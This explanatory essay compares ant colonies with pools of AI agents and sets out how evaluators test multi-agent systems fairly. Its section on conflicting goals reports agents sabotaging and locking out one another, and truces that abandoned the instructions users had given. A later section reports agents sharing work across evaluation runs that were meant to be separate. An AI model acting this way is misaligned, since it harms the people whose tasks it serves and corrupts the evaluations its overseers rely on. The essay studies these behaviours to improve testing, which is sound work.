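*Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2013) compared how well colonies and single ants chose between two nests. These ants prefer dark nests, so the researchers kept one nest dark and varied the brightness of the other. When the two were almost equally dark, colonies were more likely than single ants to choose the darker one. When the difference was large, single ants did better. On the easiest choices, single ants picked the dark nest 90% of the time and colonies 80%, according to Yong's *Madness of Crowds* (2013).

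Both results come from how a colony recruits. A scout that likes a nest goes back and leads one other ant to it. That ant inspects the nest for itself and, if it likes it too, fetches another. Once the nest has enough supporters (a quorum), the ants start carrying their nestmates there.

Repeated recruitment magnifies small differences between nests. Suppose an ant accepts the darker nest 55% of the time and a slightly brighter one 50% of the time. One ant's decision is very weak evidence of which nest is better. But if each round of recruitment multiplies a nest's supporters in proportion to these rates, the ratio of the darker nest's supporters to the brighter nest's grows by a factor of 1.1 per round. Starting from equal numbers, the darker nest has about 2.6 times as many supporters after ten rounds.

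The same feedback can lead the colony to the wrong nest. If many ants happen to find the bright nest early, they can reach a quorum before the dark one has gained support, and they may not know the dark one exists. If this happens in one move out of five, the colony's accuracy can't exceed 80%, however obvious the right answer is. A single ant that visits both nests will nearly always see which is better.

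How hard a task is for one member is therefore a poor predictor of how well the group will do. Kim and colleagues' uncertain 45% threshold suggests that AI pools also lose their advantage on easier tasks, but for a different reason, the overhead of coordination.

### Ants and people with the same puzzle

Groups and individuals usually face different problems, so their abilities are hard to compare. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, gave both the same puzzle at different sizes. The solver has to move a T-shaped load through two doorways, and most of the obvious moves fail. The smallest version was for a single longhorn crazy ant, a species that carries large objects in groups, and larger ones were for groups of ants, single people and groups of people. Because the load was scaled to the solver, a group couldn't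 succeed just by being stronger.

Very few single ants solved the puzzle, according to Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*. Groups of about seven solved it roughly half the time, and groups of about 80 always solved it given enough tries.

The ants managed this with simple rules. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls it towards the nest. After about ten seconds, it tends to pull in the direction the load is already moving, especially in a large group. In a group of seven, one newcomer can turn the load, so the load wanders and gets stuck in dead ends. In a group of 80, the load keeps going, slides along any wall it hits and often finds the opening.

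Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as a short-term collective memory. Someone who watched a single ant would not find it, because it depends on the motion of the load and on how many ants respond to that motion. As with Ashby's observers, whether someone finds a memory depends on what they count as part of the system. The researchers also simulated ants that followed these rules, and the simulated groups behaved much like the real ones. The groups' success was therefore predictable, but only for someone who knew how ants respond when others are pulling too.

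The benefit of larger groups again depended on difficulty. Popular Science reported that in another set of mazes from the same laboratory, groups of nearly every size managed the easier routes, but larger groups were far more efficient on the harder ones.

People did better than ants on average but gained much less from working together. Giancotti reports that individuals solved the puzzle in fewer than 13 attempts about 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for groups that could neither speak nor gesture and about 75% for groups that could talk. But the laboratory's own summary, the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, reports that the groups that talked did about as well as their average member and didn't match their best one. Both accounts may be right, since these groups needed fewer attempts but spent a lot of time in discussion.

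In the silent groups, the few people who pulled first set the direction, and everyone else quickly joined in. These groups kept trying the obvious moves. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people who can't discuss a choice support the option they expect others to pick, even if they have a better idea. Similarly, agents stopped pressing a decisive fact once their group had formed a consensus. In the groups that talked, people could correct one another's mistakes, but they were bad at recognising their most competent member and following them. Pappu and colleagues' teams of agents had the same trouble with their experts.

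On this puzzle, people are a better model for AI agents than ants are. The ants had no plans, but each person can understand the whole problem and plan a solution, so a group of people that coordinates badly wastes good ideas.

### Trails that trap a colony

Ants that follow scent trails can also get stuck with a bad choice. In double-bridge experiments, a colony of Argentine ants can reach food by a short branch or a long one. Ants on the short branch return sooner, so scent builds up faster there and attracts more ants. The colony usually ends up on the short branch, although no ant has measured either. But if experimenters open the short branch only after the ants have established a trail on the long one, the colony tends to stay on the long branch.

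As an invented example, suppose that an ant's chance of taking a branch is proportional to the square of the amount of scent on it, and that the long branch has ten times as much scent as the short one. About 99% of the ants then take the long branch and add more scent to it, so the mistake lasts.

Army ants can follow a trail until they die. Seeley (2002), in *When Is Self-Organization Used in Biological Systems?*, recounts a case from Guyana that the naturalist William Beebe described in 1921. A column of army ants had formed a circle about 100 metres across and walked around it for two days, gradually dying of exhaustion. Each ant was following the ants ahead, and none could tell that the trail led nowhere. Seeley also mentions a milder failure, in which some workers carry young out of an old nest while others carry them back in.

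An agent could notice this kind of problem by reading a record of what the pool had done, but agents can also copy mistakes from such a record, as they did in Vaid's experiments.

### Members that can do the whole job

The ant groups gained so much on the T-shaped puzzle partly because a single ant achieves almost nothing on it. A single AI agent can often do the whole job. At max effort, GPT 6 Sol did so well alone in Vals AI's tests that a team had little room to improve on it. A team can raise the success rate from almost zero to 100% only on tasks where a single agent almost always fails, such as the million-move Towers of Hanoi.

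Individual ants and bees are not necessarily simple. Seeley argues that most studies of self-organisation just assume that a group's members are simple, and gives the honeybee as a counterexample. Inside the hive, a worker responds to 17 known signals and 34 other cues. A scout that finds a hollow tree spends 20 to 40 minutes inspecting its volume, entrance size, height above the ground and exposure to sun and wind. It then advertises the site with a dance whose length and pace depend on the site's quality. Seeley also found no compelling evidence that workers in larger colonies are less complex than those in smaller ones.

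*The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* makes a similar objection to models that treat ants as tiny magnets and fish as light sensors. These animals have considerable individual abilities, which may help the group. In nest choice, for example, Pratt, Sasaki and Shaffer (2010) reported in *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* that a single ant can make the colony's decision if it has access to all the options. On this view, a colony's main benefit is that it can handle a larger version of the problem.

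Whether a pool of agents resembles a colony depends on how much of a particular task one member can complete, not just on how intelligent its members are. A single ant can choose between two nests but not reliably among eight. Similarly, an agent may be able to repair one function but not a million-token program.

### Different ants and identical copies

Differences between ants can help a colony choose. A press release from Hokkaido University describes an experiment in which ants tasted two sugar solutions of different strengths. Each ant accepted only solutions stronger than its own threshold. Some ants accepted both and some refused both, so neither group helped the colony tell the solutions apart. The ants with thresholds in between accepted only the stronger solution, and in all six colonies the majority chose it.

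Suppose 30 out of 100 ants accept both solutions, 30 refuse both and 40 accept only the stronger. The stronger solution gets 70 acceptances and the weaker one 30. If all 100 ants had the same threshold, they could distinguish the two solutions only if it happened to fall between them. Otherwise they would all accept both or all refuse both.

Copies of one model are more like the uniform colony. Their answers vary somewhat by chance, but Anthropic found that they still often make the same choices. Developers can add more variety by giving agents different instructions, information or underlying models. This may not help, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The varied ants did well because some of their thresholds fell between the two solutions. If every threshold had been higher than both, the differences between the ants would not have helped.

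### Why a colony has no manager

Nobody runs an ant colony; the queen lays eggs but gives no orders. Seeley's explanation of why colonies work this way suggests that a pool of agents may need an orchestrator even though a colony doesn't.

Seeley draws on the economists Friedrich Hayek and Herbert Simon to explain what central control of a large system requires. Information scattered among the members has to reach a central decision-maker, which has to interpret it and send instructions back. Seeley argues that biological systems with many members organise themselves without a centre when they lack the communication or the intelligence that central control requires. Insect colonies lack both, because no species has evolved a way to carry information quickly across the whole colony, and no individual could process it all.

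Systems with better communication than insect colonies often have some central control. An animal's nerves carry information to its brain, and swimming colonies of siphonophores, relatives of jellyfish, share a network of nerves that gives them rudimentary central control. Except for human groups, which use technology, all biological systems with powerful communication networks have parts that stay firmly connected. Seeley believes it was hard for insect colonies to evolve such a network because their workers move around.

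Decentralisation can still have advantages. A system with one manager may collapse when it loses that manager, and central control takes a lot of communication and intelligence. But Seeley thinks insect colonies are decentralised mainly because they couldn't evolve central control. Their success is therefore weak evidence that groups capable of central control do better without it.

AI agents can communicate much better than insects. An ant that pulls on a load conveys little more than a force and a direction, whereas an agent can explain a plan in ordinary language to every other agent at once. An orchestrator can also read all the agents' reports and send each agent different instructions, limited mainly by the size of its context window.

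By Seeley's reasoning, a small pool can have a well-informed orchestrator, but a very large pool needs either several layers of management or members that make more decisions themselves. A well-informed orchestrator may still make bad decisions. In Kim and colleagues' tests, orchestrators helped on some tasks and did harm on others.

### Evolved rules and written instructions

Natural selection shaped the rules that ants follow by acting on whole colonies. Seeley describes honeybee and army ant colonies as integrated units that evolved to promote the survival and reproduction of the genes they contain. Rules that repeatedly ruined colonies would have tended to disappear. This may be why ants carrying a load follow its motion more closely in larger groups, where following is more useful.

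Agents that work from a prompt may adapt badly to the size of their group, because the prompt's writer may never have tested it at that size. For example, when Paliskara and colleagues had agents compete for a shared token budget, most Sonnet 5 agents in the largest teams did nothing.

Prompts, however, can be improved much faster than a colony's rules, which take generations to evolve. New instructions were enough to fix most of the failures in Paliskara and colleagues' clinic teams. Evolution favours rules that work under the conditions colonies usually meet, so those rules can fail in unusual ones, as they did for the circling army ants. Training agents together, as Epoch AI expects developers to do, would make pools somewhat more like colonies by selecting behaviour for its effect on the group.

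### Shared interests and conflicting goals

Seeley's argument applies only to groups whose members cooperate closely because they have largely the same genetic interests. A worker ant that helps its colony usually helps its own genes to survive. Copies of one model are more alike than worker ants, but their goals can still conflict, because an agent's goal comes largely from its instructions and two copies can receive conflicting instructions.

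Anthropic tested such a conflict in an experiment it published in August 2026. In each run, three agents using the same model had four hours to convert a program from Python to another programming language. Each had instructions to use a different language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon came to believe that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

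Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model and recorded how each conflict ended. One agent could win by force by locking the others out, all but one could give up, or all three could agree on a truce. Some conflicts were still unsettled after the four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled, while runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models were usually settled within two hours.

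The high rate of truces makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some of its runs, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and may resort to force more quickly.

A truce also couldn't satisfy all three sets of instructions. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version of the software performed best, and the losers abandoned their assignments. This ended the fight by rejecting two of the three languages. What is good for an insect colony is usually good for its members too, but when the agents in a pool serve different people, an agreement among the agents may not be what those people wanted.

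Testing one agent on the same conversion would not have revealed this behaviour, because the agent would have had no rivals. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use but made the goals impossible to reconcile, so the results don't show how often such fights occur in practice.

### What carries over to pools

Some lessons from colonies still apply despite these differences, including that a group benefits when its members check things for themselves. In an experiment described by the University of Bristol, researchers radio-tagged rock ants and offered colonies a poor nest nearby and a good one nine times as far away. The colonies chose the good nest, although very few ants compared the two directly. In the related ants that Sasaki and colleagues studied, recruits also inspect a nest before they bring others to it.

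Agents on a shared forum can easily skip this step. Suppose a check lets a bad result through 20% of the time. If five agents check a bad result independently, all five will approve it about 0.03% of the time. If the first agent checks it and the other four trust that verdict, all five will approve it 20% of the time. Agents can use language to share discoveries much faster than ants can, but they can also pass on a verdict that only one of them has tested.

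Pools also face the colonies' trade-off between deciding quickly and preventing an early mistake from taking over. Suppose each scout is equally likely to find a good nest or a poor one, and stays at the first it finds. The first three scouts will all end up at the poor nest one time in eight, and the first six one time in 64. A colony with a larger quorum is therefore less likely to settle on the wrong nest because of an unlucky start, but it takes longer to decide. A pool can likewise wait for more agents to report before it accepts an answer, but this helps less if the agents share a misconception, because the later reports will repeat the mistake.

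Colonies also show that a group needs to be tested as a group. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik caution that worker ants rarely make decisions alone and didn't evolve to do so, which makes testing an isolated ant somewhat artificial. For AI agents, working alone is more familiar than working in a pool. In both cases, performance in one setting can be a poor guide to performance in the other. A biologist who had tested only isolated ants would have underestimated colonies choosing among eight nests and overestimated them when one of two nests was obviously better.

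## How evaluators test pools and what a fair test would need

Developers now sometimes test pools of agents before releasing a model, though most of their tests still use one agent. Pool tests vary in how much computation they allow, what they compare the pool with, and whether the tasks include work for more than one agent. These choices can make the same pool look much better or worse than a single agent.

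### What developers publish

In August 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems interact, published Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Anderson argues that current evaluations don't measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. The only multi-agent evaluation Anderson counts in system cards, apart from some basic tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, is Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

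That count is too low. Anthropic's card for the older Claude Opus 4.5 included a search test in which Opus directed other agents, and cheap helper agents raised its score by about 12 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on BrowseComp, a web-search test, with one agent and 93.3% with several.

The most detailed tests are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes two kinds of pool. In one, five or ten agents see the whole task and can message one another, and one of them leads. In the other, a lead agent can create any number of helpers, and each helper sees only the lead's instructions.

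On BrowseComp, the team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent. It was also 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a limit of 10 million tokens. Each team member had a limit of one million tokens, so the team's combined limit equaled that single agent's. But the two may have used different numbers of tokens, and Anthropic found that cost rose with the number of agents.

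On ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. A team of five reached a 60% pass rate on the hidden tests 2.2 times as fast as a single agent, but the team could use five million tokens and the single agent only one million. The pool with helpers had the highest final score. To find out whether that score required several agents, Anthropic would have had to give the single agent a larger token limit too.

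Anderson's criticism is stronger for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic lists the Opus 5 pool tests among general capabilities, and no heading in the card's sections on biology, cybersecurity or AI research mentions multiple agents. Anthropic's risk assessment begins with "capability evaluations of individual models". A pool could do better on the cybersecurity tests than the single-model results suggest.

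OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides dangerous capabilities by subject into biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Evaluators could test a pool in any of these categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a week after Anderson's article, has a section on unintended communication between agents, which covers whether agents search for messages from others and whether they engage with them. The section addresses what an agent tends to do, but not how much a group could achieve.

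Anthropic's card for its 5.2 models includes a report on Mythos 5.2 by an outside evaluator, METR (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). METR is known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that the model completes half the time. Pooling agents could lengthen the time horizon even if they don't communicate. With a perfect selector, ten independent attempts succeed half the time on tasks that one agent completes only 6.7% of the time, and these tasks are usually longer than the ones a single agent completes half the time.

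Academic researchers have tested many more pools, but mostly for other purposes. A literature survey whose latest references date from 2025 found 32 papers that evaluated several interacting agents. Of these, 26 measured failures to coordinate and five measured collusion, always in party games. Most had no connection to the dangers that developers plan for, though three measured persuasion, one measured the ability to operate autonomously, and one measured AI research skills. The survey covered only evaluations in which agents interact or share an environment, so it left out pools that make separate attempts and use a selector to choose among them.

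### Tasks that need more than one agent

Tasks that must be done in one sequence show little of what a pool can do. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 tasks from each of three popular benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified and GAIA (a test of general assistants), 98% of the tasks were single pieces of work or mainly serial, compared with 74% in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A low pool score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about how pools perform on jobs that divide well.

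Chen and colleagues built 48 business and software tasks, each usually with about five substantial parts that depend on one another. They tested a single agent and four multi-agent systems with the same token limits. With the model GPT-6 Luna, the single agent achieved 17.7% of the goals on average, while one multi-agent system, Meta-Team, achieved 22.6% and the other three achieved less than 10%. The order was similar with a DeepSeek model, although Meta-Team's lead shrank to two points. Meta-Team had adapted its teams on practice tasks beforehand, which may explain some of its lead.

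No system completed more than three of the 48 tasks. In one run, the agents' inspection records were consistent with one another, and so were their allocations, but 39 of 48 inspections disagreed with the allocations they were supposed to follow. Counting finished parts would have hidden this failure. A score based only on complete solutions would have been close to zero for every system, so the benchmark reports both measures.

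*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with 100 tasks that no single agent has the skills or items to complete. The tasks take place in an online role-playing game and need 3 to 20 agents. In one, lumberjacks and miners in different regions must get materials to an agent that can make a pickaxe. Each agent sees only its own surroundings and coordinates with the others by chat. The best of the four main models, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52.0% of the tasks. The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Flash in other arrangements.

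| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Several agents that share a human-written plan but can't chat | 17.6% |
| Several agents that can't chat | 22.9% |
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6% |
| Several agents that can chat | 52.0% |
| Several agents that can chat, with one seeing all messages and coordinating | 60.0% |

Pools with and without chat differ by 29 points, which is good evidence that communication matters on these tasks. The comparison with the single agent is less fair. Each agent takes one action per round, and the single agent played 28.0 rounds on average while the pool played 26.4, so even a pool of three could take almost three times as many actions.

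The samples also seem to have been small. A success rate of 28.6% matches 10 out of 35 tasks, and Shu and colleagues used a set of 35 tasks in other experiments. If they used it here, the silent agents completed only about two fewer tasks with the shared plan than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In another experiment, the pool's success rate fell from 54.3% to 29.4% when the researchers withheld documents about recipes, monsters and the locations of resources. A pool may fail because its agents lack information that a competent user would have given them, so evaluators need to put as much effort into eliciting a pool's abilities as they put into eliciting a single agent's.

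Shu and colleagues report that fewer than a third of the agents' actions contributed to success, but they count every action in a failed task as wasted. In the tasks that Gemini 3 Flash completed, about 61% of its actions contributed. Most of the apparent waste therefore comes from failed tasks, which the success score already reflects.

### Can a solo evaluation be enough?

Some researchers think a group of AI agents could have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues that Anderson quotes, warns of "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev and colleagues argue that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. If so, developers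 could test every model separately and still miss the group's general intelligence.

A sceptic could reply that a good solo evaluation already covers much of this, because an evaluator can give one agent a large budget, all the tools the group would have, and permission to create helpers. The agent can then organise a pool if that's the best way to do the task. One of Anthropic's pools for Opus 5 worked this way, and an observer could call it either a pool or a single agent with unusual tools, depending on where they draw the boundary. The small gain on BrowseComp also suggests that, on searches of that kind, a pool adds little to what a strong agent with enough tokens can do alone.

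The reply is convincing when one developer or attacker controls all the agents and the evaluator provides such a budget. It is weaker when an evaluator stops at one million tokens because more would be expensive, or when an agent that could benefit from helpers doesn't create any. It also assumes that the evaluator knows which tools and skills to combine. The group Tomašev and colleagues have in mind might consist of agents from several companies, and an evaluator might not have access to all of them.

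Anderson accepts that a solo evaluation might in theory bring out the same worrying behaviour in one agent. But it can't show how a large group would change over time as its members influence one another. This objection is stronger for behaviour than for ability, since testing one agent with everything it needs can show whether a task is possible.

### Good components, worse system

Testing the members separately can also make a pool look better than it is. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this on 2,400 real hospital cases of abdominal pain. They divided diagnosis into ordering tests, interpreting the laboratory results and naming the disease. Eight models each did all three steps alone on half of the cases. The researchers then built a pool from the best-scoring model for each step.

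On the other half of the cases, this pool named the right disease 67.7% of the time, the best single model 75.6%, and the best of the other pools 77.4%. The agent ordering tests often stopped too soon, and the agent making the diagnosis then invented test results in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% in the best pool.

The way the researchers chose the agents helps explain the result. They chose the agent for ordering tests by how many of the recommended kinds of test it covered relative to the number of tests it ordered, a measure that had almost no relation to diagnostic accuracy (a correlation of −0.06). The diagnosing agent had earned its high score with information it had gathered itself, so nobody had tested it on another agent's incomplete work. The researchers didn't know how each agent would respond to input from the others, so they didn't meet Ashby's condition for predicting a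 whole from its parts.

The models are now old. The best pool was picked from 26 using the same cases that provide its score, so luck probably raised that score a little. The best single model was picked the same way from eight. But luck can't explain why a pool built in advance from the best components scored eight points lower than one model working alone. Hospitals that buy the best product for each step would also need to test the products together.

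### Solo scores assume isolation

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in supposedly separate runs had shared findings. The UK AI Security Institute also reported that agents had shared work across evaluation runs.

Such sharing makes a solo score hard to interpret because the score may include other agents' work. Suppose an agent working alone solves a task 5% of the time, and an evaluator runs it 100 times in a row. After the first success, every later run can find and copy the solution. On average, the first success takes about 20 runs and about 81 of the 100 runs succeed, so the evaluator would record a success rate of about 81% instead of 5%.

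The leak would also hide the benefit of pooling. A communicating pool that succeeded 80% of the time would seem no better than a single agent, because the supposed single agent had itself been part of a pool. Evaluators therefore need to check that their runs are separate, for instance by comparing the success rates of early and late runs. In the example, the rate would rise from 5% in the first run to over 99% in the last.

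### A test with four arms

A fair test has to separate three possible reasons for a pool's success: more attempts, more computation, and communication. An evaluator can do this by running the same tasks under four conditions, or arms. Suppose a single attempt has a budget of one million tokens and the evaluator wants to test a pool of ten agents.

In the first arm, one agent makes one attempt with one million tokens, as in an ordinary solo evaluation. In the second, ten agents make separate attempts with one million tokens each, and a selector picks one result. In the third, a single agent has all ten million tokens and a scaffold that lets it take notes, clear its context and start again. In the fourth, ten agents share the ten million tokens and can communicate. Messages and any work by an orchestrator or selector count towards the budget.

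The invented scores below show why all four arms are necessary.

| Arm | Short proofs | Long report | Very large program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Ten attempts and a selector | 53% | 38% | 36% |
| One agent with the full budget | 41% | 54% | 37% |
| Communicating pool | 54% | 54% | 54% |

An evaluator who ran only the first and last arms would find the same 24-point gain on every kind of task. But on the short proofs, separate attempts already provide 23 of those points. On the long report, a single agent with the full budget does as well as the pool. The pool does much better than both alternatives only on the very large program, where it leads by 17 points.

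Evaluators shouldn't add together the gains from the second and third arms, because these arms are two ways of using the same extra tokens. The pool's gain from communication is its lead over the better of these two arms, provided that everything else is the same. If only the communicating agents had a better search tool, or could look in places that the others couldn't, the lead might come from that.

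The second and fourth arms also need the same selector. If an evaluator uses the benchmark's answer key to pick the best of ten separate attempts but makes the communicating pool choose its own answer, the separate attempts have an unfair advantage. It is useful to report both the score with a realistic selector and the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded, since a better selector might become available later.

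A fair test also needs equal preparation for all four arms. If evaluators spend a month improving the pool's instructions and an afternoon on the single agent's, they will mostly measure the difference in effort. They can reduce this problem by limiting preparation, using separate practice tasks, and fixing every design before the real test. These steps would also prevent them from testing 26 pools and reporting the best pool's score as if they had chosen that pool in advance.

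Detecting a small difference between a pool and the best alternative takes many tasks. Suppose the pool solves 108 of 200 tasks and the alternative solves 98. Of the 34 tasks that only one of them solves, the pool solves 22 and the alternative solves 12. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. With 800 tasks and the same proportions, the probability would be less than 1 in 1,000. Testing a pool on 800 tasks may be expensive, but a test with 50 tasks can detect only large gains.

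When the agents hold different information that nobody may combine, a single agent with the full budget still isn't a fair comparison if it has only one member's share of the information. The evaluator would then need a fifth arm, a fully informed agent, to show how far the pool is from what an agent could do with all the information.

### Size, shared errors, mixed models and cost

An evaluator can vary the size of a pool in two ways. The first gives every agent the same budget, such as one million tokens, and shows what an attacker could gain by paying for more agents. The second keeps the total fixed and shows whether dividing it helps. With 30 million tokens, for example, three agents could have ten million each or thirty could have one million each. Adding agents might improve results in the first test and worsen them in the second, because the smaller budgets leave each agent too few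 tokens to finish its part.

The separate attempts in the second arm also provide a measure of shared errors. Suppose two agents each fail on half of the tasks. If their errors were independent, both would fail on 25%. If both actually fail on 40%, the correlation is

ρ = (0.40 − 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6

Out of every 100 tasks, the second agent then solves only 10 of the 50 that the first misses, instead of the 25 it would solve if their errors were independent. Reporting this number with the scores would help others predict what a larger set of separate attempts could do.

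A pool that mixes models also has to beat its best member working alone with the full budget, and a pool of the same size made up of copies of that member. Otherwise, a gain from having several agents could be mistaken for a gain from mixing. In the hospital study, pools with three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for single-model pools. That comparison excluded one very poor single-model pool. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it gives no reason to assume that mixing helps.

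Cost should include everything the agents read as well as what they write. In the Opus 5 tests, Anthropic counted tokens across all agents but assumed when calculating prices that agents could always reread stored text at the cheaper rate, so real bills could be higher. Time needs similar care, because Anthropic estimated it from token counts and tool running times, which leaves out delays caused by busy servers. This makes designs easier to compare, but a defender with a deadline also has to wait through those delays.

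Testing at only one token budget can be misleading. If a pool needs 20 million tokens before its agents have divided the work and begun to make progress, a test that stops at 10 million will favour the single agent. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting every arm's scores at several budgets, including one as large as a well-funded attacker might use.

### Predicting larger pools

Most tests use small pools. Anthropic's Opus 5 teams had at most ten agents, and AgentWorld's tasks need at most 20. To estimate what 1,000 agents could do, an evaluator has to extrapolate far beyond these sizes, and different curves can fit the same results.

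Suppose one agent scores 30%, three agents score about 40% and ten score about 48%. Both of these invented formulas, where n is the number of agents, fit those scores to within about two points.

| Agents | 55 − 25/√n | 30 + 18 log₁₀ n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 41% | 39% |
| 10 | 47% | 48% |
| 100 | 53% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 84% |

With 200 tasks, the margin of error on each score is about seven points, which is too large to distinguish between the two formulas. Yet one predicts that 1,000 agents will do little better than ten, and the other that they will solve most of the tasks.

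Results from small pools are easier to extrapolate when agents work separately, because success then depends mainly on how often one agent solves each task. Communication adds effects that may appear only above a certain pool size. An orchestrator's performance may drop suddenly once the agents' reports no longer fit into its context window, which would make a forecast from small pools too high. A larger pool may also be the first to include an agent that makes a crucial discovery the others can use, which would make the forecast too low.

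Evaluators can test their forecasts one step at a time. After running pools of one, three and ten agents, they can record a prediction for a pool of 30 before running that pool. A wrong prediction would show that the curve fitted to the smaller pools is unreliable even for a pool only three times as large. A correct prediction would support a forecast for 100 agents much better than a forecast for 1,000, and only for the same model, scaffold and kind of task.
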